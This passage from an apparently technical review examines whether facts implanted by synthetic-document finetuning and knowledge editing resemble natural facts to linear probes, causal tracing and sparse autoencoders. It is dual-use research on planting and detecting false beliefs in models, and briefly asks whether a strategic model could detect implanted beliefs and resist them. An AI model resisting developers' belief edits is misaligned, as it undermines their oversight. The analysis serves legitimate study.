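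Before-cutoff facts make a better test, since the model had probably read reports of what really happened. But there were only five, and three misses are weak evidence that SDF can make conceivable falsehoods linearly indistinguishable from truths. Slocum and colleagues chose the 8B model to save compute, and note that belief stays level or rises with model size in their other experiments. Those experiments measured behavior, so a probe could still tell implanted facts from natural ones more easily in a larger model.

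### What the implanted true facts control for

Suppose SDF leaves a trace on any statement that matches its documents. A probe could score statements along the ordinary truth direction and subtract a penalty for the trace. The penalty would push the 450°F statement towards the false side, matching its label, and would not change the scores of statements without the trace. But it would also lower the score of a correct baking fact that SDF had implanted, which is labelled "true". If the training set includes implanted true facts, the penalty therefore reduces accuracy, and the fitting procedure keeps it small.

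Slocum and colleagues also trained probes without the implanted true facts. These probes were better at detecting before-cutoff falsehoods, although they still classified two of the five as true to a substantial degree. They again detected none of the after-cutoff facts. Slocum and colleagues conclude that SDF leaves detectable traces of synthetic data. The smaller training set should, if anything, have made the probes worse, so the improvement supports this conclusion, but it involves very few facts.

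The right version of the test depends partly on the rest of the model's training. Slocum and colleagues argue that the version with implanted true facts makes particular sense if developers also train the model on large amounts of other synthetic text. A trace left by synthetic text would then be weak evidence that a claim is false.

The traces may also have been stronger than usual in this experiment, because Slocum and colleagues left out the ordinary web pages they normally mix in. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that mixing in unrelated text, or using fewer synthetic documents, weakens the activations' bias towards the implanted topic. Both changes also affected how far the model accepted the false fact.

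### Traces of recent training

Timing could also produce such a trace. *Fresh in memory* (2025) showed that activations linearly encode how recently a model trained on something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced every name with a meaningless alias, so that the model could not recognize anyone from pretraining. They split the people into six groups and finetuned Llama 3.2 1B on one group after another, with five passes through each. Then they asked the model a type of question it had not trained on, such as what an alias means, and averaged the final-token activations for each group. Along one direction, the six averages lay on a nearly straight line in the order of training.

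Averages can differ even when individual cases overlap too much to tell apart, so they also trained probes to distinguish people in the first group from people in the last. Accuracy exceeded 90% on people left out of the probes' training, or about 80% with more natural aliases and more varied wording. Accuracy was about 85% for Llama 3.1 8B when they trained only a small set of added weights, as Slocum and colleagues do in SDF. It fell to 50% when they shuffled the probe's labels or mixed the six groups from the start of finetuning.

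Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether confidence could explain the probes' success, since a model may be surer of what it learned last. They trained probes on examples chosen so that the early and late groups matched on seven statistics of the model's output, including its entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In a separate test, they matched the groups on six statistics of the activations, including their size. At most token positions, probes trained on the matched examples did about as well as probes trained on equally small random samples.

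More training moves a group along this direction but doesn't easily erase the training order. Training on an earlier group again moved it to the recent end, and giving a group 15 passes instead of five moved it further toward that end. After another 30 passes through all six groups mixed together, probes could still distinguish the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy. An implanted fact could therefore keep some trace of having been learned late, even after much more training, although these experiments used artificial data and models of at most 8 billion parameters.

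Differences in when the model learned each fact could help a probe separate implanted facts from untouched ones. If Slocum and colleagues mixed true and false implanted facts during training, timing couldn't help the probe tell those two sets apart, which is another reason to include the true ones.

A model might also be able to use the trace. Krasheninnikov and colleagues finetuned a model to report which of two training stages an alias came from, and it was right 79.8% of the time on aliases not included in that finetuning. They ask whether a strategic model could use such information to spot implanted beliefs and resist them. Their experiment shows only that a model can learn to report the information. They leave open whether models ever use it without being taught to.

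### Detecting direct edits

Researchers have also trained classifiers to detect knowledge editing. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) edited two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with four methods. Two of these, ROME and MEMIT, locate the layers that hold a fact and rewrite weights there. The other two, MEND and MALMEN, train a second network to compute the weight changes. AlphaEdit, the method in Slocum and colleagues' comparison, builds on MEMIT.

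For each method, they kept the edits that worked and prompted the model for the fact in new words. They then trained a classifier on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. Its input was either the last layer's activation at the final token or the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next word. The table gives the range of F1 scores over both models and two collections of facts. F1 combines the share of flagged facts that were edited with the share of edited facts the classifier flagged. Guessing would score about 50.

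| Editing method | From activations | From output probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 86.0–96.8 | 89.2–96.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.3–80.2 | 67.5–86.7 |
| MEND | 52.5–60.4 | 73.0–81.9 |
| MALMEN | 48.5–62.6 | 65.2–74.0 |
| No edit | 46.2–49.6 | 46.3–50.6 |

ROME edits are easy to detect, which Youssef and colleagues attribute to the model's unusually high confidence in them. The classifier is therefore probably detecting a side effect of ROME, and certainly not doubt about the edited facts.

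Classifiers trained on an edited model worked about as well on edits to an instruction-tuned version of the same model. They also mostly carried over from one collection of facts to the other, except on MALMEN edits. For MALMEN edits in GPT-2 XL, a classifier that used both kinds of input and trained on one collection scored only 6.8 on the other, so what it learned was specific to the first collection. Youssef and colleagues left facts implanted by finetuning to future work, so their scores don't show how easily a similar classifier would detect SDF.

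### Separable does not mean disbelieved

A probe can tell implanted facts from natural ones even when the model fully accepts the implanted facts, because it can detect signs of recent training, synthetic wording or excess confidence. Slocum and colleagues found that some of the features one adversarial probe relied on concerned how normal or surprising a claim was, which they attribute to the style of the synthetic documents.

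For the egregious facts in particular, a probe could be detecting strangeness rather than falsity. One of these facts is that honeybees defending their colony can break the sound barrier. A probe that detects outlandish claims would flag this one and would also work on new topics, because the other egregious facts are outlandish too. Comparing them with implanted true facts rules this out only if the true facts are just as strange. If a probe still separated falsehoods from equally strange truths on new topics, and the documents had argued for both with equal emphasis, it would be much more likely that the probe was detecting falsity.

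### A failed probe does not mean there is no difference

Slocum and colleagues write that a false fact their probe fails to detect is linearly indiscriminable from true claims. This is too strong, because a single direction may be unable to separate the probe's labels even when the difference between implanted and true facts is easy to read from the activations. Suppose that a model has completely replaced its beliefs about cakes with the implanted ones, and that its activations also record whether it was recently trained on a topic. The table shows four statements in such a model.

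| Statement | Model's truth score | Recently trained topic | Label for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast makes bread dough rise | +1 | 0 | True |
| Salt makes bread dough rise | −1 | 0 | False |
| Cakes bake at 450°F | +1 | 1 | False |
| Cakes bake at 350°F | −1 | 1 | True |

Plotted by truth score and recency, the four statements form a rectangle whose opposite corners have the same label, so no straight line can separate the two labels. An adversarial probe that could use only these two properties would fail, although a linear probe for recency alone would pick out both cake statements perfectly. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results make such a recency signal quite likely in an 8B model. To check for it, a probe could be trained to separate implanted truths from untouched truths, and Slocum and colleagues' design already includes both groups.

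The results for MEND and MALMEN show the same problem in real data. The model computes its next-word probabilities from the same activation that Youssef and colleagues gave to the classifier, so anything detectable in the probabilities must be present in the activation in some form. Yet the classifier did much better when it was given the probabilities. It could learn nonlinear patterns, because it combined many small decision trees, but with 126 training examples and thousands of dimensions, it didn't find the pattern in the activation.

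Testing on held-out facts can also hide a difference. A probe succeeds on a new fact only if implanting left a similar mark on the facts it was trained on, and each fact might be marked differently. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a possible case in Pythia-70M, a very small model. A probe for text memorized in pretraining scored a string memorized in finetuning at 0.500 at six of seven depths and 0.521 at the other, so it did not identify the new string as memorized. The researchers then injected five strings and tested a probe on each after training it on the other four, but this also failed. They conclude that finetuning this fast, in a model this small, does not give injected strings a common linear structure, although the strings did differ from naturally memorized text. Memorized strings aren't beliefs, and five is a very small sample, but SDF on only a few facts could have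 a similar result.

Methods that don't use a probe can reveal differences too. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) compares the finetuned model's next-word scores with those of the original model and exaggerates the difference at every step of generation. Starting from vague opening words, the method recovered implanted facts verbatim, including names and exact numbers. But it needs the original model, and any model that has just learned something will differ from its earlier version, whether or not it stores the new fact unusually. A fairer test would apply the same method to natural facts, using two checkpoints from late in pretraining.

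## Are implanted facts stored and recalled in the same parts of the network?

Models seem to recall finetuned facts in roughly the same regions of the network as natural facts, partly using mechanisms formed in pretraining. But when researchers edit those regions directly, the model often learns only a shallow version of the fact. A shared location is therefore weak evidence that the model represents an implanted fact the way it represents a natural one. Most of the evidence comes from simple facts about invented people and films, and none of the studies below examines where in the network facts implanted by SDF are stored or recalled.

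### How causal tracing works

Each layer of a language model has two parts. The attention part brings information to a token from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block (also called an MLP) works on each token separately. Both add their output to the activation:

*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ,

where *h*ₗ is the activation after layer *l*, *a*ₗ comes from attention and *m*ₗ from the feed-forward block.

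Causal tracing measures how much any one of these activations contributes to recalling a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It runs the same prompt three times. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researcher saves every activation and the probability of "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors that represent "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer, so the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about. The third run has the same noise, but the researcher restores the clean run's activation at one chosen token and layer, and the model computes everything after that point as usual.

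The indirect effect of the restored activation is

P(answer | corrupted, restored) − P(answer | corrupted).

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the first two probabilities for this prompt. The third in the table is invented to complete the example.

| Run | Subject | Activation restored | P(Seattle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Intact | None | 0.923 |
| Corrupted | Noisy | None | 0.001 |
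| Restored | Noisy | One, from the clean run | 0.462 |

The noise lowers the probability by 0.923 − 0.001 = 0.922. Restoring the activation has an indirect effect of 0.462 − 0.001 = 0.461, which is half of that loss. Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps the fact's causal locus, the places whose state determines whether the model recalls the fact. When researchers trace only the feed-forward outputs, they usually restore several neighbouring layers at once.

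The map shows where information about the answer travels while the model reads the prompt. It doesn't directly show which weights hold the fact, because an activation with a large effect may only be passing on information that an earlier layer retrieved.

### The route for natural facts

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 of the subject's last token ("Needle" in the example), recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half. Activations in the last layers at the prompt's final token also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there.

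They then restored feed-forward and attention outputs separately. At the subject's last token, feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They also restored an activation while keeping the later feed-forward outputs at that token corrupted. Activations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, so these layers must work through the feed-forward blocks above them. Keeping attention outputs corrupted made no similar difference.

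These results suggest that recall happens in two stages. As the model processes "Needle", feed-forward blocks in the middle layers identify the subject and add stored information about it to the activation. At the end of the prompt, attention in later layers selects the requested property. Researchers often call the first stage enrichment and the second extraction.

### How knowledge editing writes to these sites

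ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues proposed alongside causal tracing, changes one feed-forward block in the middle layers. The block's second weight matrix *W* receives a vector *k*, which depends on the subject, and returns *Wk*, which carries the subject's properties. Meng and colleagues treat *k* as a key and *Wk* as the value stored under it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds the key *k*\* for "Space Needle" by averaging over several texts that end in that name. It then uses gradient descent to search for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Finally, it replaces *W* with

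*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*\* cancels the denominator and gives exactly *v*\*. For any other key *k*, the output changes by Λ times the number (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*. The matrix *C* summarizes the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and including its inverse minimizes the total change in their outputs.

MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands of facts at once. It puts the new keys in the columns of a matrix *K*₁ and the desired values in *M*₁, and changes the original weights *W*₀ by

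Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where *R* = *M*₁ − *W*₀*K*₁.

Here *R* is the gap between the desired values and what the old weights return, and *C*₀ stands for the keys already in use. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME forces the new association to hold exactly, whereas MEMIT minimizes the squared error across old and new associations, which makes it possible to edit facts in batches. MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers. In GPT-J (6 billion parameters), causal tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8. MEMIT assigns layer 3 a sixth of the change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

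ROME and MEMIT keep changes to the edited layer's outputs for existing keys small. AlphaEdit, the editing method in Slocum and colleagues' comparison, allows no change for a large sample of those keys.

An edit may look unnatural even if it is made where the network stores naturally learned facts. ROME's change to *W* is a rank-one matrix, so every column is a multiple of the same vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how this pattern can reveal the edited layer.

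### Edits at natural sites can still be shallow

Slocum and colleagues found that facts AlphaEdit wrote into layers used for natural recall mostly didn't behave like natural facts, so location alone isn't enough. They asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe heat safety rules in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's equipment budget. Edited models often picked up one aspect or consequence of an implanted story without the rest. SDF did much better, although it doesn't specify where in the network to store the fact.

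This result shows that writing a fact to a site where the network stores naturally learned facts is not enough, though splitting each story into one-sentence claims probably put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage. A fairer test would implant a fact that fits in one sentence and then ask the model about its consequences.

### Tracing does not predict where editing works

The case for editing at a traced site assumes that the fact is stored there and that changing it elsewhere would work less well. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J already knew. They traced each fact, used ROME to replace its answer at each of nine layers, and measured success by the rewrite score,

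(*p*_after − *p*_before) / (1 − *p*_before),

where *p* is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

Many natural facts had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME still rewrote facts well, with an average score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. At layer 6, facts with a larger tracing effect were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

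These scores are so high that tracing had little left to explain, and much of the variance probably comes from the last layer, where ROME did worse. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including ordinary finetuning of one layer or five, and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most consistently when they finetuned the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is nearly the same task as causal tracing.

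Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that the model happens to use some of them. An edit at one layer can then override what other layers contribute. If they are right, a successful edit at a layer is poor evidence that the natural fact was stored there. Finding an implanted fact at layer 18 also wouldn't be suspicious, since some natural facts have their strongest effects there too.

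### Different layers support different inferences

The layer where a fact is stored matters a lot for what the model can infer from the fact, but little for whether the model can repeat it. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, finetuned OLMo-7b, an open model with 32 layers, on two kinds of invented fact. An example of the first kind is "John Doe lives in Tokyo". To infer the language spoken in John Doe's city, the model has to retrieve this new fact and then the natural fact that people in Tokyo speak Japanese. An example of the second kind is "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe". To infer who is mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple, the model has to retrieve the natural fact that the temple is in Tokyo and then the new fact.

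Feng and colleagues kept some layers frozen during finetuning, so the model could store the new facts only in the other layers. They then measured where the model ranked the right answer among a set of options. The table gives the average rank, where 0 means the model always ranked the right answer first.

| Frozen layers | Language of John Doe's city | Mayor of the temple's city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
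| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no finetuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the facts themselves perfectly unless all layers were frozen. But facts stored only in the last eight layers were nearly useless for the language question, because the model retrieved "Tokyo" too late to look up the language spoken there. Facts stored only in the first 24 layers failed on the mayor question, because the model first has to work out that the temple is in Tokyo, and by then it has passed the layers that hold the new fact.

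This may explain part of AlphaEdit's poor results. Suppose an early layer links the words "baking a cake" to 450°F. A question containing those words would trigger the link. But if a question mentions the dessert with candles on it, the model would represent the idea of a cake only in later layers, after the edited one. Feng and colleagues conclude that researchers should edit facts at every point in the network to improve generalization. Finetuning without frozen layers already does this, since it stored their invented facts in both early and late layers.

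Their results also include a rough comparison between implanted and natural facts. To find where the model had stored a new fact, they put the finetuned weights of one component into the original model and measured how much its answers improved. For "John Doe lives in Tokyo", the important components were feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers, at the name's tokens. For the mayor questions, where the model starts from a natural fact such as Tower Bridge being in London, they used a different measure to find the components that retrieve that fact. These were again early and middle feed-forward blocks at the name's tokens. So new and natural facts that play the same role in the reasoning seem to occupy the same region. However, the two sets of results are averages over many facts and involve different measures and different kinds of fact, and they don't show that both kinds of fact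 use the same components within that region.

### Finetuned facts use machinery from pretraining

Finetuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" doesn't teach the model how to combine that fact with others, so the mechanism for doing so must already exist. Feng and colleagues propose that it forms in pretraining, when the model is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. The model could memorize the consequence separately, or it could learn to retrieve the earlier fact and derive the consequence from it. The second solution would also work for facts learned later.

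To test this, they invented a type of consequence. Each city had an animal, such as a tiger for Tokyo, and "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". The model trained on facts and consequences for one set of people, then on facts alone for a second set. It could work out the animals for the second set if it had seen the first set's facts before their consequences, or the two mixed together. It did much worse if it had seen all the consequences first, although it had learned the same sentences.

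In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a model on the facts and then on their consequences, and recorded how the second stage changed its weights. They added this change to another copy of the model, which had learned facts that paired the names with different cities and animals. The average rank of the consequences of these different facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. Adding the weight change from a model trained only on consequences improved the rank only to 8.38. The second-stage change must therefore have included a way of using facts that the first model had never been trained on. It also carried over some of the original consequences, so the first model had partly memorized them.

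SDF comes after pretraining and can presumably use the same mechanisms. But its documents spell out many consequences of the implanted fact, and a model could memorize these one by one. If the model gives sensible advice about burns in a kitchen where cakes bake at 450°F, it may be deriving the advice from the temperature or repeating something similar from its training documents. Only tests on consequences that the documents leave out can distinguish derivation from memorization.

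The network's recall machinery can also fail to retrieve a fact that is stored in the weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes a model that memorized invented biographies with over 99% accuracy on the first token of each fact. After further training on questions about half of the people, it could answer almost no questions about the other half. Training on varied versions of each biography improved its accuracy on these questions. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that varied documents were a key reason SDF generalized better than finetuning on paraphrases of the universe context.

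### Two pathways for finetuned facts

Causal tracing is poorly suited to finding where finetuning has stored a fact, because restoring an activation overwrites everything earlier layers contributed to it. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) swap weights instead in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*. They run the original model on a prompt but use the finetuned weights at chosen tokens, or in chosen components at those tokens. If the model then gives the finetuned answer, those weights are sufficient. If the model fails to give that answer when only the chosen tokens keep the original weights, the finetuned weights at those tokens are necessary.

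They finetuned four models (Gemma 1.1, a Llama 3 model, GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8b) on texts about which actors appeared together in films. Each of the three datasets had 1,000 records, written up as about 10,000 short articles and questions. One dataset paired real actors with invented films, another used invented actors and films, and the third shuffled real actors among real films, contradicting what the models had learned in pretraining. In the main test, a prompt named one actor but not the film, and an answer counted as correct if the other actor's name was among the five most probable next tokens.

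Using finetuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt recovered nearly the full performance of the finetuned model. With finetuned weights everywhere except those two places, accuracy was close to zero. In some cases one of the two was enough. At the name, the finetuned weights add the new fact to the activation, which is consistent with causal tracing. At the last token, they can retrieve the fact even when the activation for the name does not contain it, which Nief and colleagues call the recall pathway.

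One experiment tested which weights recall depends on, using the fact that a model trained only on "A starred with B" does not learn "B starred with A". One model was trained on both orders and another on only one, so the second learned the type of sentence but not the answer being tested. In Gemma and Llama, copying a few weights from the first model into the second was enough to produce most of the right answers. These weights were feed-forward blocks in the last quarter of the layers and the matrices that write attention's output into the activation. The other attention weights could stay as they were in the second model.

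This differs from the usual account of natural facts, in which the middle layers supply the knowledge and later attention picks out the answer. The models may explain part of the difference, because the usual account rests largely on tracing GPT-2 XL, where the recall pathway was much weaker than in Gemma and Llama. The method may also matter. Causal tracing finds strong effects in the last layers for natural facts too, but it cannot show whether those layers retrieve the fact or pass it on. Or the difference may be real, and finetuned facts may depend more on late layers. Weight grafting could settle this only by testing natural facts too, which requires a copy of the model from before it learned them. That seems feasible for models with published mid-pretraining checkpoints.

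Results for the shuffled films were similar to those for the invented ones, so contradicting an existing fact did not noticeably change where the new one was stored. Nief and colleagues also finetuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, with five rewordings of each. The same two places together again recovered nearly all of the performance, although each alone recovered less than it had with the artificial texts. All these tests involve recalling a fact in a single step, and Nief and colleagues note that other work has found that such updates can fail to carry over to new contexts.

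### How the circuit for a new fact develops

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, followed new facts through training. They continued pretraining GPT-2, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 on biographies of invented people, giving each person's birth date, city, field of study, university and employer. At each checkpoint they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between components that could reach over 70% of the full model's performance on these facts. They scored each connection by estimating how much the answer depended on it and kept the highest-scoring ones, 8,000 in GPT-2 Small and 50,000 in TinyLlama and Phi-1.5.

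The circuits developed in two phases. At first the set of important connections changed quickly, as attention heads (units that work in parallel within a layer's attention part) in the middle and later layers began moving the answer to the end of the prompt. After a turning point, at epoch 7 in GPT-2 Small and epoch 1 in TinyLlama and Phi-1.5, the set became more stable and performance kept rising. Ou and colleagues infer that the lower layers were now building richer representations of the people. In GPT-2 Small, they also tested the sets of connections from before and after the turning point throughout training, and the later sets ended up performing 54% better on average.

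The final circuit resembles the two-stage route for natural facts, with enrichment in lower layers and extraction in higher ones. But Ou and colleagues measured how much each circuit overlapped with the final circuit for the same new facts, which shows only that the circuit stabilized. Their largest model has 1.3 billion parameters.

The amount of training matters for any comparison with natural facts. Circuits worked better for facts that appeared more often, and the models learned new details about people they already knew more easily than facts about strangers. An implanted fact could therefore have an unusual circuit because training stopped early or because its subject was unfamiliar. With 40,000 documents on one topic, SDF is more likely to train a fact too much than too little.

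### What a proper comparison needs

Slocum and colleagues name probes and sparse autoencoders as the internal tests for SDF, but neither shows which components recall the fact. A direct test would trace implanted and natural facts in the same finetuned model, using prompts of the same form. A researcher could pair "Cakes bake at 450°F" with "Water boils at 212°F", since both prompts end just before a temperature. The facts should match in the usual ways, and also in how confidently the model recalls them. If confidence differs, the researcher should divide each indirect effect by the total drop in the answer's probability caused by the noise, as Hase and colleagues do. Without this control, a weakly held fact would show smaller effects in every component.

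The next step is to measure how much the traced components overlap. Ou and colleagues use a common measure called Jaccard similarity, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If two circuits have 8,000 connections each and share 4,000, their similarity is 4,000/12,000, or about 0.33. This score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In a network with 32,000 connections, two random sets of 8,000 would share about 2,000 on average, for a similarity of about 0.14. Circuits for two prompts with the same wording would share more, because the model has to process the same sentence.

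The right baseline is how matched pairs of natural facts score against each other. An implanted fact that scores 0.33 against natural facts is unusual if natural pairs usually score 0.6, but not if they usually score about 0.35. The spread of the baseline scores matters as much as their average, because Hase and colleagues found natural facts scattered widely across layers. This comparison, too, needs implanted true facts as a control.

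Natural facts also differ in how usable they are. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026), researchers taught a model invented associations, such as Paris with a crab, and checked whether it extended them to related subjects such as Munich. Some facts that the model could recall did not support such inferences, and the paper calls these facts inert. The linear readability of facts before finetuning predicted generalization better than recall did. An implanted fact that the model can only repeat might therefore resemble an inert natural fact, and comparing it only with natural facts that support inference would then exaggerate the difference between implanted and natural knowledge.

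Overlap alone doesn't show that both facts depend on the shared components. A researcher could test this by disabling the components that matter most for the boiling point of water and similar natural facts, then measuring how much the probability of 450°F falls. Slocum and colleagues train a small set of added weights in SDF, so a researcher could also switch these weights on only at chosen tokens and layers, much as Nief and colleagues do with finetuned weights. If the added weights had their effect mainly at the word "cakes", the model would be enriching its representation of the subject, and if they had it mainly at the last token, the model would be recalling the temperature there.

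## Do implanted facts activate the same features, and does the model register them as false?

Finetuning on synthetic documents can remove almost every sign that a model registers an implanted fact as false, at least when researchers look for words such as "false" and "wrong" in its activations. It is less clear whether implanted facts activate the same features as natural facts. The most direct evidence is about a probe trained partly on implanted facts, and we can infer little from it about the features that the facts themselves activate.

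### How a sparse autoencoder works

A truth probe measures an activation along one direction, while a sparse autoencoder approximates the whole activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each of these directions, called dictionary features, has a meaning that a person can recognize, such as baking or temperature.

The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes an activation *h* and computes a strength for every feature:

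*f* = ReLU(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the features' directions:

*ĥ* = *b*_dec + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …,

where *d*ⱼ is the direction for feature *j*, usually kept at length one. In the standard version, training minimizes

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, the autoencoder could spread each piece of information over thousands of features with no clear meaning.

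For "Cakes bake at 450°F", the result might be 4 times the baking direction, plus 2.5 times the oven-temperature direction, plus 1 times the false-claims direction. If SDF replaced the model's belief, the false-claims feature should stop activating on this sentence and start activating on "Cakes bake at 350°F".

Researchers usually name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. A dictionary can have millions of features, too many to label by hand, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to write the descriptions and then scores them. With either method, a name like "false claims" is an interpretation of examples, so the feature may respond to something slightly different.

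### Scoring the overlap

Jaccard similarity, the overlap score for circuits, can also compare the sets of features active on two statements. Here is an invented example with one implanted fact and two natural ones.

| Feature | Cakes bake at 450°F (implanted) | Biscuits bake at 425°F (natural) | Cookies bake at 350°F (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | Active | Active | Active |
| Oven temperature | Active | Active | Active |
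| Fahrenheit | Active | Active | Active |
| Dessert | Active | – | Active |
| Dough | – | Active | – |
| Textbook statement | – | Active | Active |
| Surprise | Active | – | – |

The implanted fact shares four of six features with the cookie fact and three of seven with the biscuit fact, so it scores 0.67 and 0.43, or 0.55 on average. The two natural facts share four of six features with each other and score 0.67. The implanted fact looks slightly unusual, but a single natural pair is a weak baseline. As with circuits, a researcher would need to compare it with the spread of scores among many matched natural facts.

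The plain score treats a barely active feature like a strongly active one. A weighted version divides the sum of the smaller strengths by the sum of the larger ones:

Σ min(*f*ⱼ, *g*ⱼ) / Σ max(*f*ⱼ, *g*ⱼ),

where *f* and *g* are the strengths for the two statements. Suppose the four features that the cake and cookie facts share have strength 5 in both, while "surprise" and "textbook statement" have strength 0.5 where they are active. The weighted score is 20/21, or about 0.95, instead of 0.67.

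Two statements can have a high score and still differ in the way that matters. If they share 50 features and only the implanted statement also activates a feature for false claims, they score 50/51, or 0.98. The researcher therefore has to check which features differ as well as how many.

### The features behind an adversarial probe

Slocum and colleagues used a dictionary to interpret an adversarial probe for their 8B model, but did not measure overlap in this way. They trained the probe on all 60 topics (20 false implanted facts, 20 true ones and 20 untouched) using the mass-mean method, so its direction *w* is a difference between averages.

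They scored each feature by taking the dot product of *w* with the feature's direction *d*ⱼ, then read through the 20 features with the largest absolute scores. Features with positive scores point towards the probe's "true" side, and those with negative scores point towards its "false" side. They published examples for six features.

| Rank | Score | What activates the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.358 | False claims about geography and history, such as Toronto being Canada's capital |
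| 4 | +0.343 | Being normal, for example data points that are not outliers |
| 5 | +0.330 | Labels in classification tasks, especially "true" and "false" |
| 6 | +0.308 | Traditional, cautious or responsible choices |
| 8 | −0.289 | Conspiracy theories and unsupported claims, such as that nuclear bombs don't exist |
| 14 | −0.262 | Physical "what if" questions, such as how much helium would lift an elephant |

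The classification feature is unsurprising, because the probe classified multiple-choice answers. Slocum and colleagues also consider the first feature a standard part of truth probes. They attribute the conspiracy feature to implanted facts that resemble popular myths, such as the claim that the Berlin Wall wasn't real. The feature for hypothetical questions is more interesting, and they suggest that the model may represent implanted facts somewhat like hypothetical scenarios.

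If so, this would matter more than a trace of synthetic text, because a model that represents the 450°F claim as a supposition could reason from it competently without accepting it, much as it does when told to pretend.

But the probe's direction can't show which features the implanted facts activate, because most of its training topics had ordinary labels. Suppose SDF has completely replaced the model's beliefs on the 20 false topics, and a false-claims feature has strength 1 on statements the model rejects and 0 on statements it accepts. On the 40 other topics, the feature is active on statements labelled "false". On the 20 false topics, it is active on statements labelled "true", because the model now rejects claims such as 350°F. If every topic has the same number of statements under each label, the feature's average strength is 40/60 for the "false" label and 20/60 for the "true" label.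 The probe would still use the feature as a sign of falsity, even though no implanted falsehood had activated it.

The same problem affects the hypothetical feature if ordinary false statements activate it more than true ones do. The feature could also score highly partly because its direction is similar to that of a feature for false claims. If *w* and every *d*ⱼ have length one, the squared scores can't add up to more than 1 for directions at right angles to each other. The published ranks and scores imply a total of at least 1.28 for the top 14 features, so some of their directions must overlap.

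Running the dictionary on the implanted statements would test this directly. The suggestion would be much more convincing if the hypothetical feature were more active on implanted falsehoods than on equally strange implanted truths, and about as active on those falsehoods as when the model is told to pretend.

### Surprise may come from the documents

The probe treated the features for normal and cautious things as signs of truth, so it presumably treated unusual things as signs of falsity. Slocum and colleagues attribute this to the surprised tone of their synthetic documents. A model trained on thousands of documents in which 450°F astonishes home bakers could associate the claim with surprise and still accept it.

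However, this explanation also requires the implanted true facts to have been less surprising than the false ones, either in themselves or in how the documents presented them. The probe's training statements included implanted truths labeled "true", so if documents about true facts expressed just as much surprise, surprise couldn't help the probe separate implanted truths from implanted falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues compared the wording of synthetic documents with that of web text, but testing this point requires comparing documents about false facts with documents about true ones.

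A researcher could settle this by rewriting the documents in a matter-of-fact tone, implanting the same facts in a fresh model, and training the probe again. If the probe no longer aligned with normality but the model's answers stayed the same, the feature had reflected the documents' style. If the probe still aligned with normality, the feature would reflect a conflict between the claims and the model's existing knowledge, which is closer to doubt.

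### What a dictionary can miss

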